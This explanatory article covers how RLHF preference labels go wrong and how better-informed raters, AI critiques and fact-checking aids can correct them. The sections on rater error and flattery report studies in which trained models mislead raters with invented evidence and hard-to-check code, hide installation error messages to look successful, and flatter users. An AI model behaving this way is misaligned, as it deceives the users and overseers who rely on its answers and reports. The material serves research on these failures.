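# Better-informed raters and simulated hindsight in AI preference learning

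## Preference labels and the idea of correcting them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from human judgements. A developer shows a person, called a rater, a question and two possible responses, and the rater marks the better one. This recorded judgement is called a preference label. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Raters often lack the facts, skill or time to judge well. For example, someone who knows no tax law may have two minutes to choose between two answers about inheritance tax. Researchers have tried four ways of getting better labels: helping raters check the responses, hiring experts in the field, asking for a rating only after a simulated outcome, and letting a language model stand in for a fully informed person.

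An ordinary label comes from a rater who gets no special information, time or help. An informed label comes from a rater who has relevant facts, expertise, time or knowledge of the outcome that the ordinary rater lacks. Both labels are meant to reflect the user's informed interest, which is what the user would want from a response, given their own aims, if they knew the relevant facts.

### From pairwise labels to a trained assistant

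After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about governors, senators and executive orders. A model with further training answers in two sentences and stops.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies part of that further training. In the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first train the language model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a response. In the last step, the language model writes responses to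 many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, but no program can check whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

Fitting the reward model takes a rule that connects votes with scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

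P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A gets 50% of the votes. If A's reward is higher by 1, it gets about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. These percentages depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels, which pushes the reward of each chosen response above that of the rejected one.

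The formula can also be inverted to turn a vote share p into a difference in reward. The difference is the logit of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. If 70% of raters prefer A, the difference is 0.85.

Two algorithms appear very often in this literature. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score better than expected, in steps of limited size. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

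Both are designed to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) sets out the exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. A reward difference of d between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e^(d/β), whether d reflects quality or the raters' mistakes.

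### Why the votes alone cannot reveal a shared mistake

The Bradley-Terry model treats every label as a noisy but unbiased measure of quality. Collecting more labels averages out the noise, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists one such mistake, the preference for a fluent wrong answer.

A statistical model can only partly identify such mistakes from the votes alone. Ferrara and colleagues give each rater a personal bias towards some attribute of a response that an analyst has named in advance, such as length or formatting, and add it to the reward that the rater perceives. If enough shared comparisons link the raters, the votes determine how each rater's bias differs from the others' but not the average bias. If every rater's bias towards long answers is raised by some amount and the true reward for length is lowered by the same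 amount, the predicted votes do not change. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the votes alone whether a crowd that favours long answers is right to do so.

More votes of the same kind do not help, so the benchmark must come from outside the votes. Ferrara and colleagues use either the starting model's own rate of the attribute or the developer's stated target rate, and they describe the choice between them as normative. Informed labels offer a different benchmark, based on reasoning from economics.

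### How economists measure mistakes

Economists ordinarily infer what is good for people from what they choose. This inference fails when people choose without knowing the relevant facts. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, imagine a man who takes a sour apple over a pear because he believes the apple is sweet. An economist would say that the man's mistake is his belief about the apple, not his preference for sweet apples over pears. This suggests measuring such mistakes by giving people the facts, or finding people who already know them, and seeing how much their choices differ from everyone else's.

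Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, tested how information about lifetime costs affects people's choice of light bulbs. Their 1,533 participants, from a nationally representative American panel, each had $10 to spend and chose between incandescent bulbs and an energy-saving compact fluorescent at fifteen different price gaps. They then read two screens of information and chose again, and the experimenters carried out one of the thirty choices. The treatment group learned that eight years of light cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with the fluorescent, counting bulbs and electricity. The control group read neutral facts about the bulb market. At equal package prices, about 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The information raised the amount people would pay for the fluorescent by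 $2.30 on average.

The comparison can also be made without an experiment, by studying people who are already well informed. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) matched the recorded purchases of American households with surveys of their occupations and product knowledge. Bayer aspirin cost about three times as much as a pharmacy chain's own aspirin with the same active ingredient and dosage. The average consumer bought the national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, and pharmacists 9% of the time. Much of the gap remained when they compared shoppers of similar income in the same chain, market and quarter. For most food and drink, however, chefs bought national brands nearly as often as everyone else. By the same logic, this is evidence that shoppers really do prefer those brands, and the method is useful partly because it can also detect such preferences.

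### Label bias

The idea carries over to preference labels with little change. The two responses take the place of the two products, and ordinary and informed raters take the place of the two groups of shoppers. Label bias is the systematic difference between ordinary labels and the labels that informed interest would give. If informed raters stand in for informed interest, then for a pair of responses A and B, on the scale of the reward model:

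label bias towards A = logit(ordinary share preferring A) − logit(informed share preferring A)

Suppose a user asks whether to pay off a loan early. Response A is a confident yes, and response B warns that the contract may carry a repayment fee. 70% of ordinary raters prefer A. The contract does carry a large fee, and 40% of raters who see the contract prefer A. The logit of 0.70 is 0.847 and the logit of 0.40 is −0.405, so the label bias is 0.847 + 0.405, or about 1.25. Subtracting it turns A's lead of 0.85 into a lead of 0.41 for B. If β is 0.5 and training reaches the exact solution, the ordinary labels multiply the assistant's odds of giving A over B by 5.4, and the informed labels multiply them by 0.44.

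The logarithmic scale matters because equal changes in percentage points correspond to unequal changes in reward. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while moving from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. On this scale, the raw gap between average consumers and pharmacists is 1.27, almost the same as in the loan example. The light-bulb gap is about half that.

Because the definition compares shares across a pool of raters, it can miss changes in individual preferences. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, and learning the facts moves 20 of them to B and 20 others from B to A, the share is still 70%. The label bias is therefore zero, although 40 people have changed their minds. Allcott and Taubinsky prove that information can similarly leave market demand unchanged at every price while individual errors are large. Their data contain a milder case. For shoppers close to indifferent at market prices, the estimated mistake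 was $0.94 based on market shares, but $2.11 based on the change in what the same people would pay before and after the information. Where the budget allows, it is better to collect labels from the same raters both before and after they learn the facts.

### What the correction assumes

Treating the gap between informed and uninformed ratings as a mistake requires three assumptions: that the information changes raters' beliefs but not their tastes, that it is correct and sufficient, and that the informed rater wants what the user wants.

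Economists call information a pure nudge if it only corrects beliefs, and Allcott and Taubinsky concede that assuming theirs was one is perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. Participants who read about the savings might have guessed what the experimenters wanted and gone along with it. To test this, the experimenters also told some of the treatment group about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks (its mercury and slow warm-up) and found no statistically distinguishable difference in the effect. A rater who receives a fact-check alongside two responses could similarly guess which one the researchers want chosen, and a similar control would be easy to run. Information can also change the experience. Bronnenberg and colleagues point out that if faith in a branded painkiller helps relieve a headache, telling people the truth could leave them worse off.

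Raters may also lack a settled taste that would stay the same once they knew the facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. If this is right, the ordinary and informed shares on such a question both reflect improvised answers, and calling either one the mistake would be arbitrary. The loan example is less open to this objection, since nearly every borrower would want to hear about the fee.

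It is hard to ensure that the information is correct and sufficient. A false or one-sided fact shifts votes as readily as a true one, and the formula counts the shift as a correction. True facts can also leave errors uncorrected. People may undervalue a saving that arrives in many small amounts, and Allcott and Taubinsky note that showing them the total does not necessarily fix this. In their second experiment, on shoppers at a large home-improvement retailer, information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought. They suggest that the shops already gave the control group some of the facts, or that the busier setting weakened the message. Similarly, a small gap between ordinary and informed raters may mean that the ordinary raters already knew enough or that the informed ones did not take in the facts, and a developer who sees only the two shares cannot tell which.

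Finally, the informed rater has to want what the user wants. Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that all consumers would be better off if they weighed brands as an expert does. This is plausible for two packets of the same aspirin, but less so for two answers to a legal question, where a lawyer may value completeness and the user may need to know whom to call. The formula would count that difference in taste as label bias and train the assistant to give the answers the lawyer prefers. Experts such as pharmacists also know which facts matter and how to use them, so the gap between experts and ordinary raters reflects more than a difference in facts, and giving ordinary raters a fact sheet may not close it.

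Correcting labels assumes that a label is evidence of something and can therefore be wrong. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters sometimes act instead as representatives of the public who decide how a system should behave, and labels given in that role have no separate right answer to be checked against.

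## What ordinary raters get wrong and how training magnifies it

In the earlier example about repaying a loan early, a rater might wrongly prefer the confident yes to the warning about a possible fee because they have never seen the contract. They might have the contract but lack the skill to understand its clause on fees, or have the skill but only two minutes to read ten pages. Or they might like an answer that sounds confident and agrees with what the user hoped to do. These causes need different remedies. Providing the contract helps a rater who hasn't seen it, but does little for one who can't understand it or who likes agreement. In practice the causes also overlap, since a rater who runs out of time tends to judge by tone.

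### Factual errors that overall ratings under-count

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo estimated how much different faults lower a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten faults, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself, stating something false or misrepresenting the material in the request. In a regression, refusals lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it by much less.

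The regression doesn't show whether the first group missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind. There is some reason to suspect they missed them, because factual errors are hard to find even for people who are looking. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the crowdworkers who marked faults scored 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They checked a sample of the responses themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive responses than in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were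 testing and concede that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone does not show that raters reward confidence, since better answers may also sound more confident. The models in this study are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but raters' habits have probably changed less.

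### Raters with three minutes or ten

Hosking and colleagues mostly studied how people judge existing responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how raters' errors change after a model has trained on a reward that imitates their judgements.

In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question and two possible answers. It chose one answer and argued for it. The raters were 35 experienced readers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They were given the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passage alone takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Other readers, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers.

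In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests that came with the problem, 34 on average.

The researchers trained two small models with PPO, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. For reading they tried a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's judgements of arguments for answers to reading questions, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of two models. For programming they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that students had written in a pilot study.

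Raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which:

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters accepted more outputs from the trained models, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. After training with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

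RLHF changed the outputs in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Before RLHF, the reading model's argument sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which raters easily caught. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests.

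Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Raters spent as much time on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly more. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. Because the training method was the same, this points to the flawed reward as the cause.

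However, these figures come from one team's experiment on two models that are tiny by present standards. Raters were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions even before RLHF, so their judgement was already unreliable. The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design, because the researchers made that reward resemble the raters' own tests. They also didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the errors. Giving raters more time probably wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the task-specific reward, which led to the largest rise in errors on the reading task, was based on judgements from people with no time limit.

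*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48%. On a benchmark about marketplace products, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The increases were smaller on questions about politics, ranging from about 4% to 10%. These figures describe the wording of responses and don't show whether readers also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

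### Rewarding the appearance of success

The raters in these experiments could see the whole output, but assistants that browse the web, run commands or edit files do much of their work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards in such cases.

Their imagined rater sees only a record of the work, forms a belief about what really happened, and votes for the record with the higher expected value under that belief. The votes follow the same logistic rule as the Bradley-Terry model, but standard RLHF treats them as votes about what really happened, so with unlimited data it selects the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

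Write J for the true average value of a behaviour and J_obs for its average value as the rater sees it. The rater overestimates some episodes and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways a behaviour can go wrong compared with a reference behaviour. Deceptive inflation means that both E⁺ and J_obs are higher, so the work looks better and the rater overestimates it more. Overjustification means that both E⁻ and J are lower, so the rater undervalues the work less, but the assistant has made the work worse overall to achieve this. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive.

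Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same record. Suppose training yields a behaviour that looks best but isn't. Compared with a behaviour that is best but doesn't look best, the trained behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so by the equation above its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. If its E⁺ is higher, the higher J_obs makes this deceptive inflation. If its E⁺ is not higher, its E⁻ must be lower, and the lower J makes this overjustification.

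In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 points, because the user minds not being told.

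If the assistant logs everything, it ends with 11 or −4 points, an average of 3.5, and the rater sees the true result. If it discards the error messages, it ends with 11 or −5, an average of 3.0. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver was installed, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there with 1 point. A rater who thinks these two explanations equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, the midpoint of 11 and −2, so RLHF selects it even though it is half a point worse than logging everything.

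A more suspicious rater does not necessarily help. Training still favours hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Strong suspicion can also lead to the opposite mistake, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point, but the rater values that short log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging averages −2.5, and the rater values it accurately. Training therefore favours the attempt, which usually fails but shows that the assistant is hiding nothing.

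Lang and colleagues tested these predictions only on simulated raters with known beliefs, so their work shows what follows from a given belief, but not what people believe when they read a log. They also show that DPO has the same problem, and that modelling what raters believe can sometimes correct it. The argument extends to raters who lack skill or time. Someone who cannot follow a log of thousands of lines, or reads only the end, is also judging from a partial record.

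### Why selection magnifies error

Training can favour misleading responses even if raters are right on average. Suppose that

score = quality + persuasive error

where persuasive error is whatever a response gains or loses by seeming better or worse than it is. Raters share this error, so more votes do not remove it. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for error. The raters then overrate responses as often as they underrate them.

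We now draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score. The variances of quality and error add up to 5, so the score has a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a score of 5.6. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance, so on average it also accounts for one fifth of the winning score, about 1.1, and error accounts for the other 4.5. A judge who could see quality directly would have picked a response with a quality of about 2.5.

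Choosing from more responses raises both the quality and the error of the highest-scoring one, but the ratio between them stays the same. The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses has a quality of about 1.7 and an error of about 6.9. The developer sees the score rise from 5.6 to 8.6, but four fifths of that gain is error.

The result is worse if quality and persuasive error are negatively correlated, so that the responses that flatter to deceive are also the poorer ones. With a correlation of ρ, the expected quality of the best-scoring response is 2.51 × (1 + 2ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ). For the best of 100, this gives:

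| Correlation between quality and error | Quality of the winner | Error of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| −0.8 | −1.1 | 4.5 |

When the correlation between quality and error is −0.5, choosing the best-scoring response is no better than choosing one at random, and below −0.5 it is worse. In general, this threshold is minus the standard deviation of quality divided by the standard deviation of error. When raters' errors are larger, a weaker negative correlation is enough to make selection harmful.

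The correlation can be positive or negative for real traits of responses. In Hosking and colleagues' study, cautious responses contained fewer factual errors but got lower ratings, which suggests a negative correlation. Complex responses also contained fewer errors but got slightly higher ratings, so a preference for complex language might do less harm.

Keeping the best of 100 responses is a simplified picture of RLHF. In RLHF's exact solution, if the reward equals the score in this example, average quality rises by (1 + 2ρ)/β and average error by (4 + 2ρ)/β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. Quality again falls when ρ is below −0.5, and with no correlation, error again accounts for four fifths of the gain in score. A stronger penalty makes both changes smaller but doesn't improve their ratio. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to excessive agreement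 with users, and gives conditions that link the preference data to a tilt in the reward and a later drift in behaviour.

### Flattery

Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Sharma and colleagues examined a set of Anthropic's preference data in 2024 and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

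In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

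Before release, the automated evaluations had been generally positive, though none of those that governed deployment measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's guidelines well and spent a long time with each new model. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

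The episode shows that experienced testers can sense a problem that user ratings miss, although these testers commented on tone and style and did not name the problem. It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. It also quotes OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

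The people who pressed thumbs-up had asked the questions themselves and knew their own aims, yet their ratings still seem to have favoured agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this preference in three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

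Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. When replies were labelled as coming from an AI, participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, sycophantic replies made people 25% surer that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

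The comparison probably overstates the appeal of flattery over balanced advice. In the live experiment, the critical model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint), so some participants may have marked it down for harshness. The experiment had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The live conversations also had no independent verdict on who was right, so some of the replies that took the user's side may have been fair. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of mistaken ratings because the forum's readers had already judged the user to be in the wrong.

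Cheng and colleagues also tested whether flattery would sway people less if they were told it came from an AI. They told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Those told it came from an AI rated it lower for quality and trust, but its flattery changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Facts about the dispute, such as the other person's side, might have worked better, but the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that side.

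All these participants gave foresight ratings, meaning ratings made at the end of a conversation, before its consequences are known. They had not seen whether the quarrel would heal or get worse. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) tries to supply that kind of knowledge by showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

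## Giving raters more facts, more time and help with checking

Much of the information that raters lack already exists when they rate. The fee clause is in the borrower's contract, and a factual error in an answer is there before anyone acts on it. A developer can therefore give the rater the contract, a search engine, more time or an AI assistant that helps check the response. Recruiting specialists is a different remedy because it changes who does the rating rather than what they see.

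Researchers test each kind of help by comparing the accuracy of raters who have it with that of raters who don't. In most of these experiments, raters judge whether a statement is true or which answer to a question is correct, because researchers seldom know which of two assistant responses is better.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique is a short comment that points out a flaw in a response. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI language models to write critiques of summaries of stories and articles. In one example, the summary said the story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Raters who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone.

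This figure is a count of flaws, not a measure of label accuracy. Assisted raters adopted about as many of the model's critiques as unassisted raters found in total. By subtraction, they added only about half as many critiques of their own, either because the model had already listed what they would have found or because they looked less hard. The model also had to produce a critique even when a summary was perfect, so raters still had to judge which critiques mattered.

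A second test gives better evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each summary before any model commented on it. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with an intended flaw, and raters who saw critiques found that flaw 50% more often than raters who didn't.

OpenAI continued this work in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. If that were true of every task, a developer could use the critic without the person. Jain and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which people are still more accurate than the AI, and asked what kind of help works in those cases.

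### Quotations, verdicts and opposing arguments

Their raters judged whether single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini were accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had already rated each of the 1,918 sentences, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer. The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

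The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. The researchers then tested nine forms of help on these difficult sentences, plus a condition with no help. Each condition had its own group of about 72 people. Five of the ten conditions show the pattern:

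| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

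The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. One caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the breakdown.

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, raters followed it and did worse than they would have alone, despite several warnings in the display that it could be misleading.

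The overall effect of a helper depends on how often it is right. If help adds g percentage points of accuracy when the helper is right, costs h points when it is wrong, and the helper is right with probability c, then

change in accuracy = c × g − (1 − c) × h

For the full display with verdicts, g is about 15 and h is about 16. With c at 0.605, accuracy rises by about 2.5 points. If g and h stayed the same, the display would lower accuracy if the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, the display would add nearly 12 points, but a developer with such an AI could use its verdicts directly.

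Help from an AI also changes the kind of error raters make, which average accuracy does not measure. Raters who defer to the same AI make the same mistakes, so a majority vote no longer corrects them. Suppose five raters judge a sentence that the AI has got wrong, and each decides independently with the accuracy in the table. Without help, their majority is right 71% of the time. If they see the AI's reasoning and verdicts, it is right only 41% of the time, less often than a single rater with the same help. A reward model trained on such labels would learn the AI's mistakes as if they were human preferences.

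Showing two opposing cases is a simple form of debate, a proposed method in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides. Showing both cases removed the deference but did not improve accuracy. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. They also had not trained their model to argue both sides. They report that in earlier experiments debate helped little unless the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

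In a further test, raters who reached 80% accuracy earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. Overall accuracy on the difficult sentences did not change significantly, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still deferred to them when they were wrong.

Help became less useful as raters gained experience. In a later round, with a more experienced pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences was 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A developer who tests a display only on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has begun to lower accuracy.

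Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's labels with the raters' labels. They kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of raters with quotations for the rest. This gave 91.3% accuracy over all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the same method with unassisted raters. Some of the two-point gain from quotations may come from practice, since the assisted raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

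### Twenty minutes of research and confirmation bias

Many earlier tests of debate compared it with a single adviser that researchers had told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Deferring to such an adviser is no better than tossing a coin. Real assistants are right more often, so deferring to them is more tempting and harder to improve on. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

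In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants first gave their own guess as a probability, then questioned the model for as long as they liked and answered again. Before the conversation, half also read the model's arguments for both answers, to make them consider the alternative.

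Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored significantly higher, 75%, by always accepting its direct answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments helped when the model's direct answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

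When the model's direct answer was wrong, participants still reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38%). In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions would help less against a model that makes consistent mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, RLHF made wrong arguments more consistent.

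The second study gave people web access and much more time. Its 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks, and earned at least $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first guess, read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They then did about 20 minutes of online research, without using other AI systems, and gave a final estimate. A randomly chosen half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

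The list did not help. Participants who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it 74%. In the first wave, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%), but the difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

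Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, whether the answer was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, an answer to a legal question might state three rules correctly and apply a fourth wrongly. Someone who looks up the first three finds that the AI was right each time and becomes more confident in its conclusion.

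The misplaced confidence may have another explanation. A question that misled GPT-4 may also mislead anyone who researches it, because the most prominent web pages on the subject are wrong or easy to misread. Telling these explanations apart would require a large, randomly chosen group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. The researchers recruited only ten people who worked with web search alone, and did not choose them at random. These ten were right on 73% of the questions, about the same as everyone else, so the study gives no firm evidence that seeing the AI's answer lowered accuracy. But their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have moved the accuracy of both strong and weak participants closer to the AI's own.

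Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a 2022 study with more encouraging results. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people who could question a language model did better on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension than either the people or the model alone, which suggested that questioning the model helped. In the reanalysis, participants who ended with a correct answer on the factual test had taken 4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants may therefore have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This strategy does better than either people or the model alone as long as people know things the model doesn't, but its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

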